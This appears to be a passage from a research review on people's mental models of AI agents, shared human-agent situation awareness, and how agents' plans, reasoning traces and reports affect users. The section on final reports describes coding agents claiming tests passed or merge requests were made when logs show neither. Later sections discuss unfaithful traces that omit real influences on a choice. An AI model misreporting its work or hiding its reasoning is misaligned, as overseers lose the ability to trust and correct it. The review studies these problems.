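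The fuller display looks less helpful when judged by participants' predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. On another decision, 77 per cent of participants were wrong. Many of them expected the agent to attack a tank that was weak or threatened an ally, but it attacked a more valuable fort elsewhere.

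On three decisions, the group with both aids did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly predicted an attack by assuming the agent would choose the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both aids struggled to take everything into account. The group with both aids also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The display that led to the best descriptions thus led to the worst predictions in some situations, and an average over all 14 decisions would hide this. Anderson and colleagues explained the differences between decisions after seeing the results, so their explanations need testing on new decisions. A rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would be a useful baseline for that test.

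Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because of mismatches like this. To save effort, they suggest giving these tests to a representative 10 to 12 participants. If participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. Twelve people may be enough to reveal common misunderstandings, but they are too few to justify dropping the tests, because with a correlation of 0.5 the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8.

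### Beliefs about what language models can do

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. It found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on theory. Findings about language models come from interviews, surveys, experiments and usage records, which support different conclusions.

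O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for users' mistaken beliefs in 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. Software picked out likely cases and people checked them. The assistant could only exchange text, but in 450 conversations the user made a request that assumed it had an ability it lacked. The table lists the main kinds.

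| What the request assumed the assistant could do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Open a web page or other online resource | 221 |
| Work out a mathematical answer like a calculator | 85 |
| Run code | 84 |
| Produce images, plots or sound | 62 |
| Recall an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Reach the user's own computer | 7 |

These requests are indirect evidence of what users believe, since some users may have been trying out the assistant. In an earlier version of the work, researchers could not agree on whether someone who asks if a program "works" believes the assistant can run it, so O'Brien and colleagues kept only the clearer kinds of request. The counts also don't show how common each belief is, because a user who wrongly believes the assistant has a memory may never have reason to mention it.

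The assistant's replies often gave users little chance to correct their beliefs. Only about a quarter of the conversations about online resources included an explicit statement that the assistant could not access them. In one case, a user linked to a weather dataset and the assistant wrote code with invented column names. When the code failed, it told the user to check that the columns existed. Many assistants can browse the web and run code today, so those beliefs may now be correct. An answer key for such beliefs therefore has to specify the product, its settings and the date.

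O'Brien and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Brachman and colleagues, in which users commonly expected an agentic chatbot to choose its tools by rigid rules, like a decision tree. But a language model's choice is probabilistic. Someone who believes in fixed rules will expect the same request to lead to the same action every time, and may stop checking after a few successes.

People can also know what a system does but misjudge how well it does it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compares people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence, meaning the probability they assigned to those answers. Participants read the answers, with explanations, and judged how likely each was to be correct. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely people's confidence and the model's match the actual rate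 of correct answers. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separates correct answers from wrong ones.

People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate, as one would expect if people take detail as a sign that an answer is probably correct. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, though people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'. The experiments tested single answers, so they don't show how well people judge an agent's chance of finishing a long task.

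People may work better with an agent when they can estimate its abilities more accurately. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* found that people who won a word-guessing game more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. But the survey collected these estimates after the game, so people may have learned what the agent could do by winning.

### Beliefs about memory and permissions

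The eight users who expected the Python assistant to recall an earlier conversation overestimated its memory, but other people underestimate what a chatbot remembers. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves information from conversations and uses it in later ones. Some believed that the chatbot remembered only the current conversation.

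This belief can lead people to start a new conversation to get rid of a bad instruction. Doing so clears the earlier text, but a saved memory may bring the instruction back. Others thought the memory feature worked by training the model on their conversations. The feature stores the information separately, although a provider might also use conversations for training. Many participants said they did not know how it worked, and a researcher should record this separately from a wrong belief.

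There is less evidence about permissions. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a developer who was alarmed to discover during a coding session that his agent could run scripts on his computer. Another participant had removed an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. These cases show that professional developers can misjudge what an agent can do, but not how many do.

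*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they would grant an agent. About 62 per cent said they would never give it access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent said they would never give it administrator access to the computer. These answers are preferences, and people may be wrong about what they have already allowed. The user who trusted ".gitignore" to hide the passwords might be among the 62 per cent. To detect such a mistake, a researcher would have to ask users which files the agent can open now and compare their answers with its actual permissions.

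## Scoring awareness shared between a person and an agent

An agent acts on its own record of the situation, whether or not that record is right. A soldier may see that the squad has halted while the supply robot's software still records the squad as moving, so the robot drives on alone. The soldier would correctly answer a test about the squad, so the researcher has to score the robot's record as well to find the mismatch.

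### Shared and distributed awareness

The usual definition comes from research on human teams. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, define *shared situation awareness* as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. Their example is the two-person crew of an F-15E fighter-bomber. If the pilot and the weapons officer have different ideas of where the target is, the weapons officer may release the bombs at the wrong time. If the pilot doesn't know the bombs have been released, the aircraft may still be too close when they explode. Much of what each crew member knows doesn't need to be shared, because passing on every detail would bury the useful ones.

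In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues analyse the whole system of people and devices. They argue that its members can hold quite different knowledge, as long as it is compatible and reaches whoever needs it. In their example, a firefighter carrying a gas analyser into a building stops in the doorway when the device shows that the gas has passed a threshold. The incident commander sees the firefighter stop and orders the crew back without learning the reading.

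If everyone were asked for the gas level, the commander would be marked wrong. Endsley and Jones could reply that the question is badly chosen, since the commander needs to know only that the building is dangerous. The two views will often agree when the questions are well chosen, but they differ when both parties need a fact and one can get it from the other in time. For example, a soldier may not know the robot's remaining charge but may be able to rely on a warning before it runs low. Pausing the task to ask about the charge tests what the soldier knows at that moment. To find out whether the warning works, the researcher has to track whether it reaches the soldier before the decision.

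Stanton and colleagues applied their view to a simulated frigate operations room. They watched officers deal with air, surface and underwater threats, and interviewed an expert about the decisions involved. They reduced the material to 64 "knowledge objects", such as radar, range and intent, and linked them in a network by relations such as "has" and "causes". Twelve of the objects had five or more links. The crew used ten of those 12 while engaging targets, but only five while identifying them. In *Distributed situation awareness in an airborne warning and control system*, Stewart, Stanton and colleagues similarly found that who held which knowledge changed with the phase of the operation.

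Researchers can use such a network to decide who needs which information, and when. But it doesn't score anyone's knowledge as right or wrong. The frigate network describes the ideal knowledge for a mission, so it would look the same whether the crew had identified an aircraft correctly or misidentified it.

### Sorting the answers

To score shared awareness, the researcher first lists the questions that both the person and the agent need to answer. If a soldier works with a robot, for example, the list leaves out the robot's motor temperature because it matters to the robot's controller but not to the soldier. Endsley and Jones suggest looking for common needs in facts about the system, the surroundings and the other team members, in how each member's actions affect the others, and in what each member will do next.

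The researcher then pauses the task and the agent's planning, and prevents the person and the agent from exchanging information. The person answers from memory, and the researcher takes the agent's answers from its saved state. Finally, the researcher compares both sets of answers with an independent record of what was true. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) lists the possible outcomes, which come from earlier work by Jones and Endsley. The table applies them to an invented test with 20 questions.

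| Outcome | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 11 | Both have the rally point at the farm |
| Only the soldier right | 3 | The squad has halted, but the robot's record has it moving |
| Only the robot right | 4 | The robot has registered a blocked track that the soldier missed |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | Both have the bridge open, but it is closed |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1 | The rally point is 400 metres away, but the soldier says 200 and the robot has 700 |

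The soldier answers 14 of the 20 questions correctly (70 per cent) and the robot 15 (75 per cent). Both are right on 11 (55 per cent). They agree on 12 (60 per cent), because they also give the same wrong answer to one question.

The 55 per cent depends mostly on the two individual scores, so it is a weak measure of how well the two share information. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5 per cent, of the questions. That is 10.5 questions, only half a question below the actual result. With these individual scores, the number that both got right had to be between 9 and 14.

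Even a result well above the independent figure wouldn't prove that a soldier and a robot had shared information, because some questions are easy for everyone. Both can detect rain, for example, without communicating. A better baseline pairs each soldier's answers with the record of a robot from another team that went through the same scenario, using only questions whose correct answers were the same for both teams. If real partners score no higher than these artificial pairs, there is little sign that they shared information.

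The percentage of agreement is also misleading by itself. Another pair could reach 60 per cent by both answering six questions correctly and giving the same wrong answer to six more. The researcher should therefore report how many questions had each outcome.

On the distributed view, the team had 90 per cent of the answers, because at least one of the two was right on 18 questions. That figure is too high, because knowledge doesn't help if it stays with someone who doesn't need it. Suppose messages and display records show that five of the seven facts known to only one party reached the other before a decision depended on them. The team then had the facts in time on 16 questions, or 80 per cent. The gap between 55 and 80 per cent would suggest that the team relies heavily on timely warnings, which may work well as long as the radio does not fail.

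### Why a shared error is the most dangerous outcome

If the soldier and the robot have different answers, one of them may notice the difference and check. Endsley and Jones consider a shared error the most dangerous outcome because nothing within the team points to a problem. An aircrew may stay on the wrong course until a terrain alarm warns of a mountain they didn't expect. In the invented test, comparing the two sets of answers would reveal eight of the nine questions on which somebody was wrong, but it would miss the one about the closed bridge, where both gave the same wrong answer.

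Agreement can also make people too confident. A soldier who thinks a bridge is open but is unsure may become more certain after seeing it marked open on the robot's map, even if both relied on the same old map or the soldier first got the idea from the robot's display. This is a particular risk with agents because their operators often see much of the situation through the agent's sensors.

For the same reason, the researcher can't use the agent's record as the answer key for facts about the surroundings. The robot would score 100 per cent against its own record, and the mistake about the bridge would count as a question that both the robot and the soldier got right. The soldier's score would fall from 70 to 60 per cent, because the three questions that only the soldier got right would count as wrong.

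Shared errors may be too rare to compare between displays. If one of 20 questions produces a shared error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, even if the questions are independent. Researchers can get more useful data by staging faults that could mislead both parties, such as an outdated map, and recording how often the person discovers them.

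### What counts as the agent's answer

Most agents in these studies can't report a belief in words, but they can be scored on the information they hold. Stanton and colleagues treat the gas analyser as having some awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. If the question is "Is the squad moving?", the robot's answer can be the value its software has stored for the squad's state. The researcher should decide before the trial which stored value answers each question.

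The value should come from the part of the agent that chooses its actions. In the self-driving car described earlier, an emergency system braked for a cyclist although the planner had received no data about cyclists. A log of the whole car could have recorded the cyclist as detected, which would have hidden the fault in the planner.

Some agents store probabilities instead of definite answers. If the robot's software gives a 60 per cent chance that the bridge is open, the researcher can score "open" as its answer and treat the 60 per cent as a confidence rating to compare with the soldier's own. The software may also have no way to represent some facts, such as a soldier being injured. Missing and wrong values both count against shared awareness, but the researcher should record them separately because a better sensor might correct a wrong value but not a missing one.

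If the researcher can't read the relevant values, as may happen with a neural network, they can use the what-if method described earlier and change one fact in the agent's input to see whether its action changes. A robot that picks the same route whether a bridge is open or closed is probably not using that fact in its choice. This is weaker evidence than a readable value, because the robot might have registered the closure and picked the route for another reason.

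A language-model agent can answer questions, but each question becomes part of the text it works from and could change what it does next. Questioning a copy of the agent is safer because the original can continue undisturbed. The researcher should still compare the copy's answers with the log, since a plausible answer may not match the information the agent acted on.

### The agent's picture of the person

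The original SAT model covers what an agent should show its operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises the model so that information also goes from the operator to the agent. Each conveys its goals, reasoning and projections to the other, and both keep track of who is responsible for which part of the work.

An agent may make a plan that satisfies three constraints, while an operator who has read a new intelligence report may know that one of those constraints no longer matters. To improve the plan, the operator has to see which constraints the agent used, and the agent needs a way to receive the correction. The revised model lets the person intervene in the plan, the reasoning or the projected outcome.

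The supply robot already had part of this. Its display showed how it had interpreted its human teammates' actions, so a soldier could see if it had mistaken a halt for an advance. But the controls for correcting the robot were only planned. The experiments behind the revision varied what agents showed people, and the paper leaves open how much teams would gain from giving agents similar information about people.

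The two-way model requires questions about the person, such as what the soldier is about to do or whether he or she is too busy to respond to a message. The answer key for the soldier's intentions has to come from the soldier, just as the key for the robot's plan comes from the robot, so each is right about its own intentions almost by definition. If the researcher included "Where does the robot plan to go next?" in the 20 questions, the robot would get that mark automatically. It is better to score such questions in one direction only, testing the soldier on the robot's plans and the robot on the soldier's. Questions about the surroundings and the division of work can still go to both, because either can be wrong about them.

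People can also be wrong about what their teammates know. Berggren (2014) includes assumptions about other members' knowledge in team awareness, and Stanton and colleagues think a team works best when its members know where to find information and where to send it. This matters for the three questions that only the soldier answered correctly. A soldier who realises that the robot has missed the halt can stop it, but one who assumes it has detected the halt will probably do nothing. Asking "Does the robot have the squad as moving or halted?" would tell these soldiers apart.

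### Studies of human teams

Saner and colleagues tested an index of shared awareness on 17 people training to coordinate military rescues. Over five scenarios, the exercise stopped 15 times for the same seven questions, such as how many incidents people knew of and how serious the threat was in each. The researchers then compared all 136 possible pairs of trainees. For each question, they calculated

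similarity = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two people's proportions correct. If both scored zero, the similarity was also zero.

When an answer can only be right or wrong, this formula gives 1 if both people are right and 0 otherwise, so its average is the proportion of questions both got right. But most of the questions in the exercise had a part for each incident. Suppose there are four incidents, and one person correctly rates the threat in only the first two while the other does so in only the last two. Both score 0.5, so their similarity is 1, although they have no correct answer in common.

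This probably explains why the average similarity was 0.60 even though individuals averaged only 27 per cent correct. Averaged over all pairs, the share of facts that both people know can't be higher than the average individual score. The index must therefore have measured mainly how close people's scores were, so two equally ill-informed people could get a high similarity score.

Saner and colleagues also lowered the scores of people who had reported too many or too few incidents, which reduced the individual average to 21 per cent and the shared average to 0.40. They wanted the correction to penalise pairs more when their errors differed, but it squares each person's error before adding the two, so it treats overcounting and undercounting alike. If there were three incidents, a pair who reported two and four would get the same penalty as a pair who both reported four. The researchers acknowledge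 that their index can't separate agreement from accuracy. They also lacked the detailed records needed to count shared errors.

Pairs in which both people had experience of rescue procedures scored higher on the corrected index. Unexpectedly, pairs with weaker links to the central team that was supposed to collect and pass on information also scored higher, although the early scenarios showed the opposite pattern. Both results are tentative because only three trainees had the relevant experience, and the analysis treated the 136 pairs as separate observations although each person belonged to 16 of them.

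Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and colleagues look for team awareness in how members coordinate. Gorman, Cooke and Winner defined it in 2006 as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions", as quoted by Saner and colleagues. To test for it, a researcher can stage an event that no member can handle alone. For example, a drone's camera might show that a bridge on the robot's route has closed, and only the soldier can approve a detour. The researcher records when the drone detects the closure, when the soldier and the robot receive the information, and whether the robot turns before it reaches the bridge.

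Scoring shared awareness from what the person and agent do doesn't interrupt the task, and it works even when nobody can read the agent's internal state. But the robot might turn back only because its battery is low, or everyone might know about the bridge and still fail because the soldier is under fire. A few questions right after the event would help show whether the outcome reflected their awareness or something else.

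Saner and colleagues suggest that their results support the coordination view, because workload and experience did not predict what individuals knew. But with only 17 people, the exercise could easily have missed an effect of either.

### Experiments with people and agents

*Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 papers from 2004 to 2021, lists shared cognition and situation awareness among the main topics of research on human-agent teams, but describes the field as young. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness* (2024) calls for deeper research on team awareness when some members are autonomous systems. Two recent experiments studied human-agent teams without measuring the agent's side of shared awareness.

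In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style to a Human Team* (Kap, 2022), 46 people led a simulated search-and-rescue team that included an agent. For some participants, the agent adapted its explanation style to the team leader's role, and for the others it chose styles at random. People with the adaptive agent trusted it more, found it easier to understand and rated it as more aware of its user. Neither their measured situation awareness nor the team's performance was significantly better.

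The user-awareness rating measures how well people felt the agent understood them, not what information it had about them. Kap chose the explanation styles using a pre-experiment questionnaire, so an agent could seem attentive without tracking what its leader was doing at the time. To test the agent's awareness, a researcher would have to compare its record of the leader's current task and intentions with what the leader reported.

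Rodriguez (2023), in *“Good Enough” Agents*, had 104 people each work with two simulated AI agents to catch a moving target, and varied how reliable the agents were. Trust and situation awareness helped explain how the agents' reliability was related to performance. But a less reliable agent could hurt the team by losing the target or by leaving the person with a different idea from the agent's of where to go. Comparing each agent's stored target position with the person's answer and the true position would help show which of these happened.

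## How visible plans and reasoning affect users of language-model agents

The supply robot's designers chose what its display would show, whereas a language-model agent writes much of its own display. The model that chooses the agent's actions also writes its plan, its comments on each step and its final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has assumed that somebody designed the display. An agent's account can be clear and well organised and still be wrong about what the agent did.

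### What agents show their users

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven agents that click and type in ordinary software on a user's behalf, such as OpenAI's Operator. Such agents may show the user a plan to approve, a running list of steps, a *reasoning trace* (the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action) and a final report. The table gives invented examples for an agent working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

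| Display | Example | What it mainly conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to approve | Open the aquarium's website, find both prices, compare them | Projected actions |
| Running list of steps | Opened the ticket page | Present state |
| Reasoning trace, or a summary of it | The page lists no youth price, so an estimate will do | Reasoning |
| Final report | Annual passes would save the family $200 | Final state, and sometimes past actions |

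*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) also sorts what agents communicate into state, reasoning and projected intentions, and adds a second scale that runs from immediate actions through short-term plans to long-term goals. The plan in the table is short-term. It lists the steps, but not how likely they are to work or what the agent will do if a price is missing, so a user who approves it has seen the agent's intentions but no forecast of the result.

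Many users never see the full reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead. Findings about full traces may not apply to those companies' products.

### Editing the plan and overseeing its execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people delegated six everyday tasks to an agent in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. For each task, the agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and about half could oversee its execution by approving each action, commenting on it or replacing it. These halves overlapped, so there were four groups, which could edit the plan, oversee its execution, do both or do neither. The agent's original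 plan was good for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with top marks for quality or distrusted any other plan. In all four groups, an average of about 50 per cent of answers were calibrated, the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. Participants came close to doing that. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87 per cent trusted the good plans and the same share trusted the flawed ones.

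This answer key is too strict, because a flawed plan can still work. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent completed the task correctly for 78 per cent of the people who left everything to it. The plan for a trip to Japan got the top score, but only 6 per cent of the same group got a correct result. As with the supply robot's battery, the researchers needed one key for the plan and another for the outcome. But the plan for two currency exchanges never worked, because it put both in one step and the agent could take only one action per step. More than 80 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan still trusted it.

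Involvement had no consistent effect on results. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes for three of the tasks and for all six.

| Task | Neither | Oversee only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Alarm (good plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip (good plan, often badly executed) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| All six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

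Editing the plan helped when it had a fault people could fix, but did harm when the plan was already good. Overseeing execution helped with the trip task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. The differences across all six tasks were not significant.

Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident, but it did not make them better at telling which plans to trust. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear structure made them convincing. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

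The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, so the success rates are out of date. With a stronger model, users would have fewer bad plans to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. They may well still tend to trust a plan that looks tidy.

### Checking the steps afterwards

Users often want to do something else while an agent works and check the result later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well users can do this with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists each action with a short explanation and stores screenshots.

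In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company tried tasks that included the aquarium question. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three of the six users noticed. The information was available, but users found the explanations and screenshots long and repetitive.

The researchers then tested three summaries with 12 participants, most of whom had taken part in the first study. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its actions, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants' explanations suggest another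 reason for the flowchart's poor result. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly.

In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full list of steps. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the standard one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Those who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. This difference is based on only 11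 missed errors per display, but it is worrying because a confident user is unlikely to check again.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people who programmed with a coding agent. They readily noticed faulty output when the failure was visible, but they often missed defects that produced no visible failure and remained confident. A list of steps does little to help users find a hidden defect unless something prompts them to look at the right step.

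An agent's recorded steps can be very useful once users know that something has gone wrong. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user who examined a coding agent's steps in an interactive display and found that it had finished its technical research but failed to turn the results into a web page. The fix was to give the agent permission to write files. The final output alone would probably not have led him to that fix, although this is a single case with no comparison group.

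### What the final report leaves out

A user who doesn't want to review an agent's steps can read its final report instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The software that runs the agent writes these logs automatically, so they provide a check on the agent's own account.

On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. This low figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. Each statement could match at most one action, and the median report made four statements while the median session had 59 actions. Even a perfect report of that length would cover less than 7 per cent of the actions. Users also don't need a report to mention every action, such as each file the agent opened.

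False statements in the reports matter more. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. According to another, the agent had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. The researchers checked 99 statements by hand and found support in the log for only 36. They chose the sample to cover different verdicts from their checking software, so the result isn't an estimate of how common unsupported statements are in general.

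The agents also abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A user who approved the plan might then read the report as confirmation that the agent had followed it. Part of this pattern may come from the researchers' measure, because a log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. The researchers controlled for the log's length but not its variety.

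The study didn't test human readers, so it can't show how many people such reports mislead. But *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users must currently either rely on a report that may be inaccurate or inspect the agent's steps themselves.

### Whether a trace helps people judge an answer

Most experiments on reasoning traces use single answers rather than long tasks. The more useful ones measure reliance by recording how often people accept right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of five groups of about 25 people saw different material with the answers. The table adds sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the group averages.

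| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The trace seems to have helped them recognise good answers, but it was a poor safeguard, because they still accepted over half of the wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

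The researchers prefer showing arguments on both sides. People who saw these arguments were the only group that both accepted clearly more right answers and rejected clearly more wrong ones than the group that saw nothing. This display looks promising, but people who saw it accepted wrong answers only 7 percentage points less often than those who saw the full trace. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

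Participants also said whether the material helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They called the trace helpful in 57 per cent of cases and the argument for the answer helpful in 83 per cent. A different model had written that argument afterwards, so people can feel that they understand a model's reasoning after reading text that played no part in producing its answer.

Other results also depend on whether researchers analyse the model's right and wrong answers separately. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that 20 volunteers were 29 per cent more accurate and 25 per cent more confident with a model's explanations than without them. People can become more accurate by copying a model that is usually right. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting parts of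 the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one moral situation, presented in a picture and a short text, and read a model's reasoning about it. The researchers had planted an error in some of these passages. Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the passages with a contradiction, 66 per cent of those with an invented detail and 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16 per cent of the sound passages. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors, but did not change how much they trusted the model.

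Readers found omissions hard to notice even though they had the picture and text for comparison. Someone reading the trace of an agent that has worked for an hour may not have the web pages or files in view, so a missing step could be even harder to notice.

Park and colleagues also found that trust closely followed agreement with the model's verdict. But readers did lose trust over faults they could see in the reasoning. Average trust was 3.2 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.3 for reasoning with a contradiction, and 2.2 for reasoning with an invented detail. The paper's conclusion that users often trust a model regardless of flaws in its reasoning is therefore too strong.

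Stated trust can also change without a change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links a model's claims about research papers to the evidence. Participants reported less trust in the model, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. A researcher who asked only about trust might have concluded that the display made people more careful.

### Whether readers know which steps mattered

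A person can judge an answer correctly without knowing how the model produced it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) directly tested whether people know how a model reasons by asking them which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced a later sentence.

The researchers took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 for 15 simple arithmetic problems. To make the answer key, they chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left the rest unchanged and had the model write the target again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not explain a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as having influenced the target if the rating was 2 or less, and as having had no influence if it was 8 or more.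 They left out cases in between.

Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Readers also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each and averaged 29 per cent correct, against 25 per cent for guessing. With the earlier correction for guessing, they knew the answer to about 5 per cent of the questions. Neither spending longer on a question nor being familiar with reasoning traces helped.

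On half of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same answer, so they weren't simply guessing. But that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time. Readers scored 38 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 per cent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Shared assumptions about how the text worked seem to have led them to the wrong sentences.

One problem suggests what those ideas were. It asks how far a man runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the reader must identify which earlier sentence in the model's reasoning led to "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began a different sentence about what to find first. A reader would sensibly pick the earlier sentence that repeats the distances, but deleting it made little difference, probably because the problem itself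 still contained them.

The answer key therefore shows what made the model write that sentence at that point, not what makes the sentence true. It misses any influence that two sentences share, since deleting either one leaves the other in place, and it covers influence on the next sentence rather than on the final answer. The low scores are good evidence that people can't tell from reading which sentences influenced the model, but not that they misunderstood the arithmetic or would fail to notice a wrong price in an agent's trace.

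### Traces that train models well but read badly

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, studied whether text that is useful to a model is also readable. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. The training material was DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations generated by a program. Training on the full traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

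The researchers also had 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, read and rate five examples. The full traces scored about 3.5 out of 5 for how well people understood the reasoning, compared with 4.6 for the summaries. People also rated the traces as about twice as mentally demanding to read as the program's derivations.

People rated how well they felt they understood, but nobody tested what they had learned. Given the illusion of explanatory depth, the summaries might have made readers more confident without making them more knowledgeable. The training result also concerns what other models can learn from a trace, not whether DeepSeek-R1 needed every part of it to reach its own answer.

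Readers in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also complained that traces were long and repetitive. Some checked the plan at the start of a trace, others looked for key assumptions, and one looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. So two people who have read the same trace may have checked quite different things.

### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what determined the model's action. A trace can be faithful but wrong, as when a model misreads a price and its trace gives the misread price as the reason for its choice. A trace can also be unfaithful even though every statement in it is true, if something else determined the choice. Some authors use the word differently. Bhambri and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate "faithfulness" by how well the reasoning fitted the given facts.

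Researchers can test a trace's faithfulness by changing the model's input. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to choose the best of three hotels, then add a line saying the user's boss likes the second one. If the agent switches to the second hotel but its trace mentions only price and location, the trace has left out an influence on the choice. *MamaReason* (2026) cites studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues as evidence that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers.

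The other way is to change the trace and see whether the action changes. *MamaReason* describes a method by Lanham and colleagues that cuts a trace short and has the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the rest of the trace may not have been needed. But the cut also disrupts the model's usual format, which could itself change the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) addresses this by replacing the missing half with neutral text of the same length. With this control, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect on whether the model decided to intervene.

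A reasoning trace may also show little of how the model solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What a user can learn from a trace

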